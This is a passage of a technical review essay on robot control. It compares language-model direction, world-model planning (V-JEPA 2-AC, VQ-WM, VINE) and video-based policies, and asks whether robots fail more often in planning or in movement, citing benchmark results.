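In a more recent test, the startup Generalist asked its specialised model, GEN-1.5, to put a block in a bowl covered with a piece of paper, and the robot removed the paper without being told to. A day later, Robocurve found that Anthropic's general-purpose model Opus 5 could do the same by controlling an arm directly, although it took seven minutes instead of seven seconds. This supports the claim that general models can improvise in small ways, but GEN-1.5's success shows that a robot may not need a general model, at least for an obstacle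 this simple.

### Slow answers and missing skills

Slow responses are a serious problem when a general model controls every movement. Astra pauses for seconds at a time to work out its next move. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, and the models in Berman and colleagues' tests produced at most one every two and a half seconds. The researchers paused the simulator while each model responded, so their results for direct control are a best case. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton who spoke to Understanding Robots, doubts that Astra will take over robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. Astra is also too large to run on board, so a robot would need a smaller local model in case the internet connection failed.

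The objection is much weaker if the general model only chooses the steps, because the VLA can keep moving while the general model decides, as π0.7's movement policy does. Hansen and Xu say that ER 2 can reason about the next step while the robot carries out the current one, which avoids most pauses.

Another criticism is that carrying out the steps is harder than choosing them. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* said he used to doubt that language models were much use to robots, because they could list the steps for making tea but the robot still had to pick up the teapot. Sharrock and colleagues partly agree. Figure's planning model had only seven billion parameters in 2025, and they took this as a sign that demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher didn't need a more capable planner. But they expected planning to matter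 more as robots' physical skills improved.

The robot's skills also limit what a model directing it can achieve. SayCan had 551 possible skills, and each new one needed a policy, a success estimate and a description. The Swiss startup Flexion Robotics reduces this work by having robots practise skills such as opening doors and climbing stairs in simulation. A higher-level model then chooses among the skills, having learned the usual order of steps from videos of people. In *A startup taught humanoid robots to retrieve packages*, Jacobs describes a demonstration in which the robot used stairs and a lift to collect a parcel, unpacked it and put the contents in a drawer. One successful demonstration doesn't establish how often the system works, and the robot can still fail when it switches from one skill to the next.

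Using a VLA avoids the fixed list because it accepts any instruction. But it also removes SayCan's protection against impossible steps, unless engineers add a way to estimate whether the VLA can carry out a given instruction. If the language model writes "squeeze the catch and pull out the basket", a VLA that has never learned this movement may carry out the nearest familiar routine instead. The language model might detect from the video that the basket hasn't moved and reword the instruction, but rewording won't help if the VLA hasn't learned the movement. With direct control, a general model can attempt a movement that no skill provides. But the catch requires precise handling, and Astra did badly at that on *RoboDojo*.

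## The view that the robot should predict the outcomes of its actions

When a language model directs a robot, a mistake may become apparent only after the robot has acted, when it may be too late to undo. Supporters of prediction want the robot to try its options first in a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene will change after an action.

Supporters of this view mainly argue that the effect of a movement doesn't depend on what the person asked for. Pulling the handle opens the fryer whether the goal is to load it, empty it or clean it, so a robot that can predict this effect can use it for a goal that nobody demonstrated. A world model can also learn from failures, since a missed grasp shows what happens when the gripper closes in the wrong place. Unlike a symbolic planner, it doesn't need rules written by people.

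### Trying movements in prediction

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot planner of this kind, V-JEPA 2-AC. An encoder trained on internet video turns each camera image into a set of numbers that summarises the scene. A second network predicts how those numbers will change after a given movement of the robot's hand. It learned this from under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, with no labels for the task or whether the attempt succeeded. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) hypothesises that predicting a summary is easier than predicting every pixel.

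The user specifies the goal with a picture. The planner then looks for the movements whose predicted result is closest to it:

$$(a_1^*,\dots,a_T^*)=\arg\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\big\lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\,s,z)-z_g\big\rVert_1$$

Here $z$ and $z_g$ are the summaries of the current image and the goal image, $s$ is the position of the hand, and $P$ is the predicted summary after $T$ movements. The planner searches with a procedure called the cross-entropy method:

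1. Draw a batch of random movement sequences.
2. Predict the scene that each sequence would lead to.
3. Score each prediction by its distance from the goal.
4. Keep the best few sequences, and calculate their average and spread.
5. Draw a new batch around that average, and repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
6. Carry out the first movement of the final average, take a new picture and start again.

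Suppose the gripper should move 10 centimetres to the left. The first batch of candidate movements goes in all directions, but the best ones might be 6 to 13 centimetres to the left. The second batch clusters around that range, and later batches narrow it further. The robot starts again after each movement so that it can correct for slightly wrong predictions.

The researchers tested the planner on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a VLA fine-tuned on the same collection of robot data, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts. The researchers manually tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

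The robot took 16 seconds to choose each movement, evaluating 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. Planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per movement, even with a tenth as many candidates. At that speed, moving one object takes over an hour.

### Why the planner can't look far ahead

In those timed tests, V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one movement ahead, and that movement could cover at most about 13 centimetres. Planning further ahead is difficult partly because each prediction becomes the input to the next, so errors accumulate, and partly because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each step, there are 100 sequences of two steps and ten billion of ten. The cross-entropy method has to find good sequences while trying only some of them.

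A short horizon is a serious problem when a necessary step makes the scene look less like the goal. The goal picture for the air fryer task would show a closed fryer and an empty counter. Opening the fryer moves the scene away from that picture, so a planner that looks one movement ahead has no reason to do it. (The picture also can't show whether the potato is inside.)

For the pick-and-place tests, the researchers avoided this problem by dividing the task into steps themselves. They supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner made four movements toward the first picture, ten toward the second and four toward the final goal.

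As *VJEPA* (2026) recounts, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that machines should predict at several timescales so that they can plan in large steps and fill in the details later. *RoboJEPA* (2026) scales up the V-JEPA 2-AC approach with a bigger model but keeps the same planning procedure, in which the robot uses the cross-entropy method and carries out only the first movement of each plan.

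### A map of the Tower of Hanoi

*Vector-Quantized World Model* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a planner called VQ-WM that searches over situations instead of movements. The Tower of Hanoi shows the difference. With four disks, the puzzle can take up to 15 moves, and most positions allow three legal moves, so there are roughly 14 million sequences of that length. But the disks have only 81 legal arrangements, and a search that keeps track of the arrangements it has already checked needs to consider each one only once.

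VQ-WM has to build its map of situations from video. It starts with V-JEPA 2's encoder and trains a controller to move the robot from one recorded scene to another that came shortly afterwards. It also trains a predictor to simulate the controller's progress. The simulation gives an estimate of how hard one scene is to reach from another:

$$d(z,z')=\min\{k\le R:\lVert\hat z_k-z'\rVert_2\le\epsilon\}$$

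$d$ is the number of actions the controller must take before the predicted scene $\hat z_k$ comes within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the target $z'$. If that takes more than $R$ actions, $d$ is infinite.

The system then selects a limited set of recorded scenes, called codes, so that the controller can reach at least one code from every scene in the data. It assigns each scene to the code that the controller can reach fastest, and learns which codes can follow which. If one recording goes from code A to code B and another from B to C, the system can plan a route from A to C that no recording contains. It finds the shortest route with a breadth-first search, which checks all one-step routes, then all two-step routes, and so on. The controller follows this route code by code, using the camera to correct its movements.

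In a simulated version of the puzzle, the system succeeded in about 90% of attempts at its best when it grouped scenes by how easily the controller could reach them, compared with 40% when it grouped them by how similar their summaries were.

The main test used a real robot arm and six pairs of starting and goal positions, with three attempts at each. The table shows the average share of the 15-move puzzle that each system completed.

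| System | Trained on full solutions | Trained on short pieces |
|---|---|---|
| VQ-WM | 99.6% | 100% |
| Cosmos Policy | 76% | 5% |
| π0.5 | 23% | 3% |

Cosmos Policy, which is built on a video model, and π0.5 could both make a single move perfectly after training on expert data, and the short pieces they trained on contained up to five moves. They therefore had much of the necessary skill but couldn't join the pieces into a full solution. V-JEPA 2-AC made no progress even on single-move tasks. When the researchers gave it six pictures per move, showing stages such as grasping and lifting, its progress on single moves rose to 94%. With the same help, and after training on short pieces, it reached 27% on the full puzzle.

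This is unusually clear evidence that search can combine known steps where imitation fails. VQ-WM planned about five minutes of movement in under a second, and it planned only once per attempt. But the baselines did no searching while they ran, and a conventional symbolic planner solves this puzzle easily when given the disks' positions. Xu and colleagues used such a planner to generate the practice data, so the recordings contained only legal moves. VQ-WM also rejected any transition that wasn't in this data.

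How the method would work in a kitchen is less clear. Each code stands for a whole scene, so moving the smallest disk counts as a different transition for each arrangement of the other disks. The puzzle has only 120 such transitions, or 240 counting both directions, and the simulated data covered all of them. A kitchen has far too many to record. A symbolic rule for picking up an object applies however the other objects are arranged, whereas VQ-WM can join two recordings only where they pass through scenes that share a code. Still, in simulated tests that included a cube, a drawer, a window and buttons, Xu and colleagues report 75.3% success, compared with 47.3% for the next best planner. The system had not yet been tested with spoken or written requests.

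### Pictures of the next step

A person had to choose the extra pictures, called subgoal images, that helped V-JEPA 2-AC. π0.7 gets its subgoal images from a generative model built on BAGEL, an image generator and editor with 14 billion parameters. The model receives the current camera images and a text description of the next subtask, and generates the views that the cameras should record once the subtask is complete. Ai and colleagues trained it on the last frame of each labelled segment of a demonstration. While the robot works, the model generates new images whenever the subtask changes or four seconds pass.

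The policy then has to infer which movements lead from the current view to the pictured one, a problem called inverse dynamics. Generated pictures contain flaws that real frames don't, so Ai and colleagues also trained π0.7 on many generated pictures.

This explains how the pictures could help π0.7 move food from the microwave to the fridge. In training, the same scene always led to the opposite routine, so π0.7 may repeat that routine despite the words of the instruction. A picture of the food in the fridge shows π0.7 the destination, so it doesn't have to infer it from the words. Ai and colleagues credit the image model's web training for this result. Comparing it with an image model that lacked such training would test that explanation.

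However, π0.7 follows the one set of pictures it receives and doesn't compare possible futures. If the image model draws the food in the wrong place, nothing in this process produces a better alternative.

### Learning from failures which steps to avoid

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, built a system called VINE that compares alternatives one subtask at a time. Before the robot moves, a high-level model proposes several next steps, such as pushing a box aside or lifting it out of a drawer. It writes a description of the scene it predicts after each step, then proposes further steps from there, building a tree of possible plans. A version of π0 carries out the plan with the highest estimated chance of success.

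Those estimates come from successful and failed demonstrations. The training target for the value $V$ of a scene $n_k$ is

$$y_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the attempt ends there in success}\\ 0 & \text{if it ends there in failure}\\ \gamma V(n_{k+1}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. The third line passes results back to earlier scenes. If attempts that leave a can in front of the drawer handle tend to fail, the scenes leading up to that point get low values too, and the search avoids them.

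The table shows success rates in simulation with objects or layouts that differed from those in training.

| System | Inserting plugs | Packing a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 26.7% | 57.5% |
| One plan, no failure data | 24.4% | 45.0% |
| Tree search, no failure data | 28.9% | 52.5% |
| Tree search with failure data | 42.2% | 67.5% |

Search by itself helped only a little, and on the drawer task it did worse than π0 alone. Most of the benefit came from better estimates of which plans would fail. Failure data did not help without the planner, since a version of π0 trained on it with success labels scored 11.1% and 42.5%. Considering up to four options per step instead of one raised success with the plugs from 28.9% to 44.4%, but allowing five lowered it to 40%. Planning took 24 to 33 seconds.

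On a real robot, VINE succeeded in 65% of attempts to put a sponge of a new colour in a cabinet, compared with 55% for π0, and in 55% of attempts with a towel, compared with 30% for π0. People had demonstrated every strategy it could choose from, such as folding the towel first, so the results show that a robot can learn to pick the safest known approach, but not that it can invent one. VINE normally keeps to its original tree even if the scene changes, but letting it switch plans when its movements became uncertain raised success on the drawer task to 74%.

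### Policies built on video models

By late 2026, many developers were replacing the vision-language models in robot policies with video models. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* argues that a vision-language model learns to describe the world but not to predict what happens to a mug when the gripper closes. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument because it develops video models for robots. Yilun Du, whose team built a video-based system, similarly says in Harvard Gazette's *New kind of AI model gives robots a visual imagination* that language contains little direct information about physical behaviour.

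These policies are called world action models. In the usual form, which *EVO-WAM* (2026) defines, the model generates a stretch of video and the matching movements together:

$$(\hat V,\hat A)\sim p_\theta(\hat V,\hat A\mid h,\ell)$$

Here $h$ is what the robot has sensed, $\ell$ is the instruction, $\hat V$ is the predicted video and $\hat A$ is the movements. Other versions generate the video first and then infer the movements from it. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) points out that in these versions, learning to predict video doesn't train the part that moves the robot.

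A policy can generate one possible future without comparing several, and some of these policies generate none while the robot is working. Fast-WAM learns from video prediction during training, then chooses the robot's movements from the current images alone (*HWAM*, 2026). Skipping video generation saves time, because generating good video is slow enough to reduce how often the robot can update its movements (*ZimaBlue*, 2026). Other models come closer to planning because they also predict how valuable an outcome would be, which gives them a way to rank their options. *SimForcing* (2026) lists Cosmos Policy among these.

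| System | What it predicts | What it compares before acting |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | A summary of the scene after a movement | Hundreds of movements |
| VQ-WM | The next code | Routes to the goal |
| VINE | A description of the scene after a subtask | Sequences of subtasks |
| Cosmos Policy | Images, movements and their value | Nothing in the Hanoi test, though its value estimates allow planning |
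| π0.7 | Pictures of the scene after the next subtask | Nothing |
| Fast-WAM | Video, during training only | Nothing |

A video model has to be very fast to compare many alternatives. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* reports that DreamDojo can simulate the results of a robot's movements at ten frames a second for over a minute and supports planning. V-JEPA 2-AC tested 8,000 candidates for each movement. At DreamDojo's speed, simulating one second of video for each candidate would take more than two hours if the model ran them one after another, so a robot would need to test far fewer or run many at once.

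The predictions also have to be accurate. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* reports that leading video generators model physics poorly, and that how realistic their videos look doesn't indicate how well they model it. Chen (2026), in *Video Prediction Policy 2*, found that existing world action models often predict the wrong motion in open-ended settings, which leads to the wrong action. After further training on varied, captioned videos of objects being handled, Chen's model beat the strongest alternative by 18.5 percentage points on real tasks it hadn't trained for.

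*What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, points to a different weakness, in turning predictions into movement. It tested predicted futures that had almost never led to successful action. When a separate inverse-dynamics model chose the movements, the robot succeeded 47% of the time on unseen tasks. In those cases, the prediction was good enough to act on.

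## Whether the plan or the movement fails

Zhao and colleagues found cases in which a robot's prediction was good enough to act on but its movements failed. The five views disagree about how common such failures are. If robots mostly choose the wrong steps for a new task, then symbolic planners, self-prompting and direction by a language model should help most. If they choose the right steps but carry them out badly, they need more physical data, because a better planner would not improve their movements.

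### Replacing one half at a time

Researchers can separate planning failures from movement failures by replacing one part of the system at a time with something that makes no mistakes. They first give the robot a correct plan and measure how much of it the robot carries out. Then they let the robot's planner choose the steps and have a simulator carry out each one perfectly.

Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, ran both tests in a simulated home. They based 40 tasks, each about ten steps long, on a survey of what people would ask a household robot to do with appliances such as microwaves and dishwashers. π0.5, fine-tuned on 340 demonstrations, moved the robot, and a small open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, chose the steps. In one version, the planner could also send commands to the appliances over the network, so the robot didn't have to press buttons. The table shows progress,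 defined here as the share of the plan completed before the robot first missed a step.

| | π0.5 moves the robot | π0.5, plus network commands | Perfect skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B chooses the steps | 6.6% | 9.2% | 34.1% |
| Correct plan | 6.3% | 24.2% | 100% |

A correct plan helped more when the robot's movements were more reliable. It made no real difference when π0.5 did all the physical work, but added 15 points when software could operate the appliances and 66 points when every movement succeeded.

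A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the planner chooses each step correctly with probability $p$, the robot carries it out with probability $q$, and the two are independent. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then

$$P(\text{success})=(pq)^n$$

If a robot chooses each step correctly with probability $p=0.9$ and carries it out with probability $q=0.5$, it completes a five-step task 1.8% of the time. Perfect planning would raise this only to 3.1%, whereas perfect movement would raise it to 59%. With $q=0.95$, the robot succeeds 46% of the time, and perfect planning would raise this to 77%, compared with 59% for perfect movement. Planning is now the bigger problem, even with the same planner. So if adding a planner to a policy that moves poorly brings no benefit, that doesn't show that the policy's choices were good.

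Pyo and colleagues' low figures for movement partly reflect their small training set, which had only three full demonstrations of each task. The test also used new arrangements of the same 40 tasks, so π0.5 didn't have to improvise. The study is therefore better evidence of how planning and movement interact than of which one usually fails on a new task.

### Reaching for the right object

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, looked for the same distinction in policies that have no separate planner. They wrote 50 simulated tasks in which a robot arm puts one object on another, and varied the objects, the wording and the clutter on the table. They counted the robot's intention as correct if its gripper ever came within a small distance of the right object. They also recorded whether it grasped that object and completed the task.

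The best policy was a version of π0 that started from the vision-language model PaliGemma and trained on a single robot dataset.

| Test | Reached the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 100% | 87% | 68% |
| New object to pick up | 91% | 77% | 66% |
| New destination | 99% | 71% | 44% |
| Extra objects on the table | 85% | 62% | 25% |
| Extra objects and an indirect description | 55% | 27% | 15% |
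| Average of all 50 tasks | 90% | 67% | 49% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that these models usually plan correctly but can't reliably carry out the plan. The averages fit that conclusion, but on the standard tasks, the robot reached for the right object every time and still failed almost a third of them. Much of the gap between planning and execution therefore comes from the ordinary difficulty of grasping and placing things, and would exist even if nothing in the request were new. When the robot had to pick up a new object, it completed nearly as many tasks as usual.

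It is also easy to score well on intention. The standard scenes contain only the object to move and its destination, so the robot has little chance to choose wrongly. A gripper that passes the right object on its way to another one gets full credit, and so does a robot that picks up the carrot and puts it in the wrong place. Intention scores fell too when the researchers made the choice harder. When asked for "orange juice" with an orange nearby, all the models they examined often went for the wrong object.

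This explains most of the apparent conflict with Emukpere and colleagues, who concluded that robots keep their skills but lose the link between words and objects. Their scenes had five objects, so the robot had more chances to choose wrongly. The number of plausible alternatives can affect how well a robot appears to choose.

Extra physical data evidently doesn't improve movement in every setting. Two versions of π0 trained on the same dataset, but one had first trained on Physical Intelligence's much larger collection of robot data. That version completed only 30% of the tasks, compared with 49% for the other. This is a single comparison on one simulated arm.

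### Answering questions with a cube

A robot may also choose badly because it has lost knowledge that its vision-language model once had. Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* with a task that needs very little dexterity. The robot sees two pictures and an instruction such as "put the cube on the more smiling person", and answers by placing a cube on one of them, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers adapted 1,720 questions from existing tests of vision-language models and asked each one twice, swapping the pictures the second time.

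The table compares OpenVLA with Prismatic, the model it was built from, which answered in text. It also includes Magma, a VLA built from a different model and trained on images and text as well as robot data.

| Subject | Prismatic | OpenVLA | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Shape | 85% | 64% | 81% |
| Emotion | 82% | 48% | 72% |
| Reading a clock | 96% | 49% | 77% |
| Traffic symbols | 76% | 46% | 80% |
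| Famous people | 99% | 50% | 94% |
| Animals and plants | 82% | 52% | 77% |
| Counting | 52% | 48% | 51% |

OpenVLA scored 89% on colour, which shows that it could put the cube on the picture it chose, so clumsiness can't explain why it was guessing in most other subjects. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) likewise says that robot training makes models largely lose their original abilities with images and text.

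The evidence is weaker for π0. It also scored near chance on almost everything except colour, but so did its source model, PaliGemma, when it answered in text. On colour, PaliGemma scored only 47%, compared with 86% for π0. The question format probably didn't suit PaliGemma, so its scores don't show what π0 knew before robot training.

Some of the knowledge may still be in the network. Kachaev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from the internal activity of each layer. In the middle layers of the vision-language part, these classifiers often did better than chance, but their accuracy fell towards the layers that produce movements. For π0, the best classifier averaged 65% accuracy in the vision-language part and 55% in the action part, so the information seems to weaken between the two. However, a classifier can find information that the network never uses,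 so these results don't show that better connections between the two parts would let π0 answer correctly.

A robot model can be strong in knowledge but weak in movement, or the reverse. Magma kept far more knowledge than π0, yet in Fang and colleagues' tests it completed only 22% of the tasks, less than half as many as the better π0 model. The comparison favours π0, because Fang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the relevant robot data but used Magma as it was. Several groups are trying to combine knowledge and movement skill in one model. *Bring Back Language to Actions* merges the parameters of a robot model with those of another model, without further training. *Actions as Language* (2025) writes movements as text, so that the robot training data is more like the data the model learned from before, and tests this method in more than 800 real-robot trials.

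Robot training can make a model lose knowledge, which is a reason to let a separate model that never goes through that training choose the steps. Using a separate model does not help with Magma's problem.

### Planning with perfect skills

Most tests of planning alone use simulators in which a command such as "open the fridge" always succeeds if the action is possible. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave 18 language models a written description of a home and tested how well they could turn a request into precise goals, break the task into intermediate goals, write the sequence of actions, and state what each action requires and changes.

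On 100 long household tasks, GPT-4o wrote a successful plan 47% of the time and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview 81%. The most common mistake was a missing step, such as taking an object from a box without opening it, which caused 36% of GPT-4o's plans and 6% of o1-preview's to fail. This is the same mistake as putting a potato into a closed air fryer, but no robot arm was involved here, so the error was in the plan. Models also misread goals. When asked to serve a meal, all of them put the chicken directly on the table instead of on a plate, because people say "put the chicken on the table" without mentioning the plate.

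These models are now out of date, and newer results on the benchmark need checking. *ReCAPA* (2026) presents its system as better than o1-preview, but the system scored 77% for writing action sequences, below the 81% that Li and colleagues recorded for o1-preview.

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models, which receive images, on both choosing steps and controlling movement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at choosing steps, scoring 64% and 68% in two simulated homes. When models had to specify the gripper's position and angle, the best, GPT-4o, scored 29%, even with labels marking the objects in the image. These models had learned from text and images, not from robot data, so their low scores on movement are weak evidence that movement is the harder part for a VLA.

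Longer tasks lowered the planning scores as well. In one of the simulated homes, Claude succeeded in 96% of basic tasks and 58% of long ones. Images made surprisingly little difference in the other home, where GPT-4o scored 56% with them and 58% without. The simulator returned text feedback on whether each action had worked, which gave the model much of the information it needed but would not be available in a real kitchen.

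Models from 2026 plan better but still make many mistakes. In Pyo and colleagues' simulated home, where every skill worked perfectly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reached 57% progress, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 47% and the weakest of the five planners 10%. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was not tested. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 78% of attempts at 16 tasks that depend on memory, compared with 31% for GPT-4o and 91% for people. The test used an "oracle planner", which appears to handle the movements. Astra beat people at two of the four counting tasks, but it succeeded in only 36% of attempts at picking up an object again after watching a video, compared with 92% for people.

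### Why the answers differ

The coaching experiment with π0.7 was half of the two-way test on a real robot. With step-by-step instructions from a person, π0.7 could do the long tasks, but π0.5 and π0.6 still couldn't. The main obstacle was therefore planning for the newest model, and following instructions or moving for the older two. π0.5's failure also agrees with the results from the simulated home, where a correct plan didn't help it. If policies keep improving, planning the wrong steps should cause a growing share of failures.

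The answer also depends on the task. Putting a carrot on a plate requires almost no planning, so nearly every failure will look like a failure of movement. In the Towers of Hanoi, π0.5 could make single moves perfectly but couldn't combine them into a solution. The air fryer task is in between, with four steps, only a few sensible ways to order them, and one awkward handle.

Researchers also mean different things by a plan. In Yang and colleagues' analysis of failed attempts at controlling an arm, planning errors are the largest category, at 44%. These errors are inaccurate gripper positions, which Pyo and colleagues would count as failures of execution. A coach also supplies more than a list of steps, including the wording and timing of each instruction.

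A plan can list the correct steps and still be inadequate. *LERa* (2025) describes a simulated robot that followed the benchmark's own plans with near-perfect skills but completed only about 75% of its tasks. The plans didn't allow for objects hidden in cupboards and drawers, so a robot looking for a knife might go to an empty drawer and then continue to the next step without the knife. Better movement wouldn't prevent this failure, but a planner that could make the robot look in the next drawer would.

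### Failures between the plan and the movement

Suppose the planner outputs "open the air fryer" and the robot opens a drawer instead. The robot skilfully carried out a familiar routine, but it was the wrong one for the instruction. Under the two-way test, this would be a failure of movement, because the planner's step was correct. More practice at pulling handles wouldn't fix it, though, since the robot already does that well.

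It is more accurate to divide each step into three parts:

$$P(\text{success})=P(C)\;P(A\mid C)\;P(S\mid A,C)$$

$C$ means that the planner chose a correct step, $A$ that the robot attempted that step, and $S$ that the attempt succeeded. The formula ignores lucky successes after a wrong choice. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the robot completes 43% of its steps. The two-way test would give a 48% success rate on correct instructions, which makes the robot's physical skill look much worse than 80%.

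The views overlap on the middle term. Paired demonstrations, which give the same instruction in contrasting scenes, could raise it, and so could a planner that words its instructions to suit the policy. *TouchWorld* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a planner that chooses the wrong step and one that chooses a correct step the robot never learned to carry out. In its tests, a planner with four billion parameters, trained on the phases of the tasks and given a memory, did better than one with 32 billion without that training, so knowing what this particular robot could do apparently helped more than general knowledge.

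Timing can also cause failures when the planner and the movement model each work. In the simulated home, the planner, Qwen3-VL-8B, could change its instruction every five seconds, while the movement models, π0.5 and GR00T, typically needed 22 to 24 seconds to pick something up. More than 80% of the instructions the planner replaced had lasted only five seconds, and it never selected waiting or continuing with the current step. The handoff study found a related problem, in which one skill succeeded but left the robot where the next couldn't start. Neither problem appears in a simulator that completes every step perfectly, so planning scores from such tests probably overstate how well a real robot would perform.

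### An experiment on one robot

To determine whether the plan or the movement fails for one robot, researchers would need to test all the combinations on real tasks that it had not trained on. For the combinations that require perfect skills, a human operator can steer the robot by remote control, so no simulator is needed. The operator should see only the current instruction and follow it literally, even if it is a mistake, to avoid correcting the plan.

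| Who chooses the steps | Who moves the robot | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own planner | The policy | How often the robot fails unaided |
| A person | The policy | How much a correct plan helps |
| The robot's own planner | A human operator | How much reliable movement helps |
| A person | A human operator | Whether this robot can physically do the task |

The person choosing the steps should use fixed wording and see only what the robot's cameras see. Fixed wording would keep that person from gradually finding the phrases that work best, which may have contributed to π0.7's success. For every step, observers would record whether the instruction was right, whether the robot attempted it and whether it succeeded. In some attempts, the operator would also move the robot to a good starting position between steps, to measure how much the success rate drops when one step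 leaves the robot badly positioned for the next.

The test would need about a hundred attempts per combination to distinguish reliably between success rates of 40% and 60%. Those attempts should cover several dozen tasks so that one awkward appliance couldn't determine the result. The researchers should also search the training data for close matches to each task, since a robot repeating a memorised sequence would appear to be planning well.

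Knowing whether a robot's planning or movement is weaker still wouldn't show which remedy works best, because varied demonstrations might improve both. The researchers could spend the same number of hours on two copies of the robot, recording more physical demonstrations for one and coaching the other's planner, then test both on tasks neither had practised. If the extra demonstrations helped more even when the original robot's main problem was choosing steps, that would be strong evidence for broader data. If coaching helped more, the planner's supporters would have the better case until the robot's movements again became the weaker half.

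## Whether recombining skills can be learned or has to be built in

Supporters of the five views also disagree about where the ability to recombine skills comes from. Those who favor broader training data expect a policy to acquire it by learning enough different tasks, and they can point to π0.7's air fryer task as evidence. Those who favor symbolic planners think engineers have to build it in, as explicit rules and a program that searches over them. Their evidence is the Towers of Hanoi.

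### What π0.7 had already seen of air fryers

After π0.7 loaded the sweet potato with coaching, Ai and colleagues searched at length for where it had learned about air fryers. They found two episodes from a home in which a robot closes an air fryer, along with footage from DROID, an open dataset recorded on Franka robot arms. They say these recordings are quite different from what their mobile robot did, and take this as a sign that π0.7 assembled the behaviour from separate parts.

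The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the arm in the DROID footage opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to the test. Each of the task's four steps has a counterpart in the data. The DROID footage covers opening the fryer and putting something in, the home episodes cover closing it, and picking up a small object is one of the most common actions in any robot dataset.

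The coach also supplied the order of the steps. Without a coach, π0.7 made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. That attempt is closer to improvisation, but one video of a partly completed task is weak evidence.

Even so, a handful of recordings is little to learn from (each LIBERO task comes with 50), and π0.7 had to adapt what it learned from the Franka arm to a different robot. π0.5 and π0.6 also did very poorly with the same coaching. If they trained on the same recordings, the recordings alone can't explain π0.7's success.

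### Whether remixing is enough

Ai and colleagues accept that π0.7 may mostly be "remixing" skills and behaviours from other situations, but they argue that this is the essence of compositional generalisation, their term for combining learned parts in new ways. They add that whether a behaviour is truly new makes little practical difference, because either way a user can ask the robot to do the task instead of collecting data for it.

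The first part of this reply is right, since improvisation always starts from known skills. The disagreement is about how large the known parts are. If one recording already contains most of the task, the robot has little left to combine.

The second part is less convincing, because a difference that may not show on any single task becomes important over many. Suppose a household has 50 containers and 200 objects that could go in them, which makes 10,000 pairings. A robot that recombines skills has to learn 50 ways of opening and 200 ways of grasping, or 250 skills. A robot that relies on close matches needs a recording similar to each pairing. Even if one recording covers ten similar pairings, it needs 1,000 recordings.

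BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, as saying that once a model starts remixing, its capabilities grow "more than linearly with the amount of data". Recombination would produce this kind of growth, because a model could combine each new skill with all the existing ones. The company's experiment, which removed the most varied fifth of the data, shows that variety matters, but it has too few data points to show whether capabilities grow faster than linearly.

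### Why novelty is hard to prove

Labels are a poor guide to what a very large dataset contains. Of the two home episodes that Ai and colleagues found, one was labelled "push the frying basket into the airfryer", and the other had a label about putting the basket down at the left of the counter. A text search for "close the air fryer", or even just "air fryer", would miss both because their labels spell it as one word. Relevant behaviour can also occur during another task, such as when a robot wiping a counter pushes a fryer shut.

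Watching a sample of the recordings doesn't solve the problem. If reviewers watch 3,000 random episodes from a dataset of a million and see no air fryer, they can conclude only that at most about 1,000 episodes contain one, at the usual 95% confidence level. In π0.7's case, the relevant examples were two episodes and some outside footage.

Researchers also have no agreed measure of how closely a recording must resemble a task before the task stops being new. A bottle doesn't look like a sweet potato, but the order of the steps is the same for both. The closest match for the arm's movement might be a recording that involves an ordinary kitchen drawer.

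Ai and colleagues think some of π0.7's knowledge of air fryers came from the web data used to train its vision-language model, rather than from robot recordings. The model that generates its subgoal images was also trained on web data. But they left out recordings that earlier models had made during tests of generalisation, so π0.7 couldn't learn from previous attempts at its own test.

The Decoder compares the dispute to data contamination in language models, where test questions appear in the training text. Contamination is harder to detect in robot data because two recordings of the same task never match exactly.

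Researchers can partly avoid the problem by designing tests in which copying the closest recording fails, as Ai and colleagues did when they reversed the table-clearing task. In the air fryer task, researchers could leave a bowl in the basket. A robot that followed the sequence in the DROID footage would push the potato against the bowl, while one that understood the purpose of each step would take the bowl out first.

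### Learning a planner's rules from demonstrations

Someone usually has to write a symbolic planner's rules by hand. Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, describe a system that learns them. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines neural networks with explicit rules. It works in five stages:

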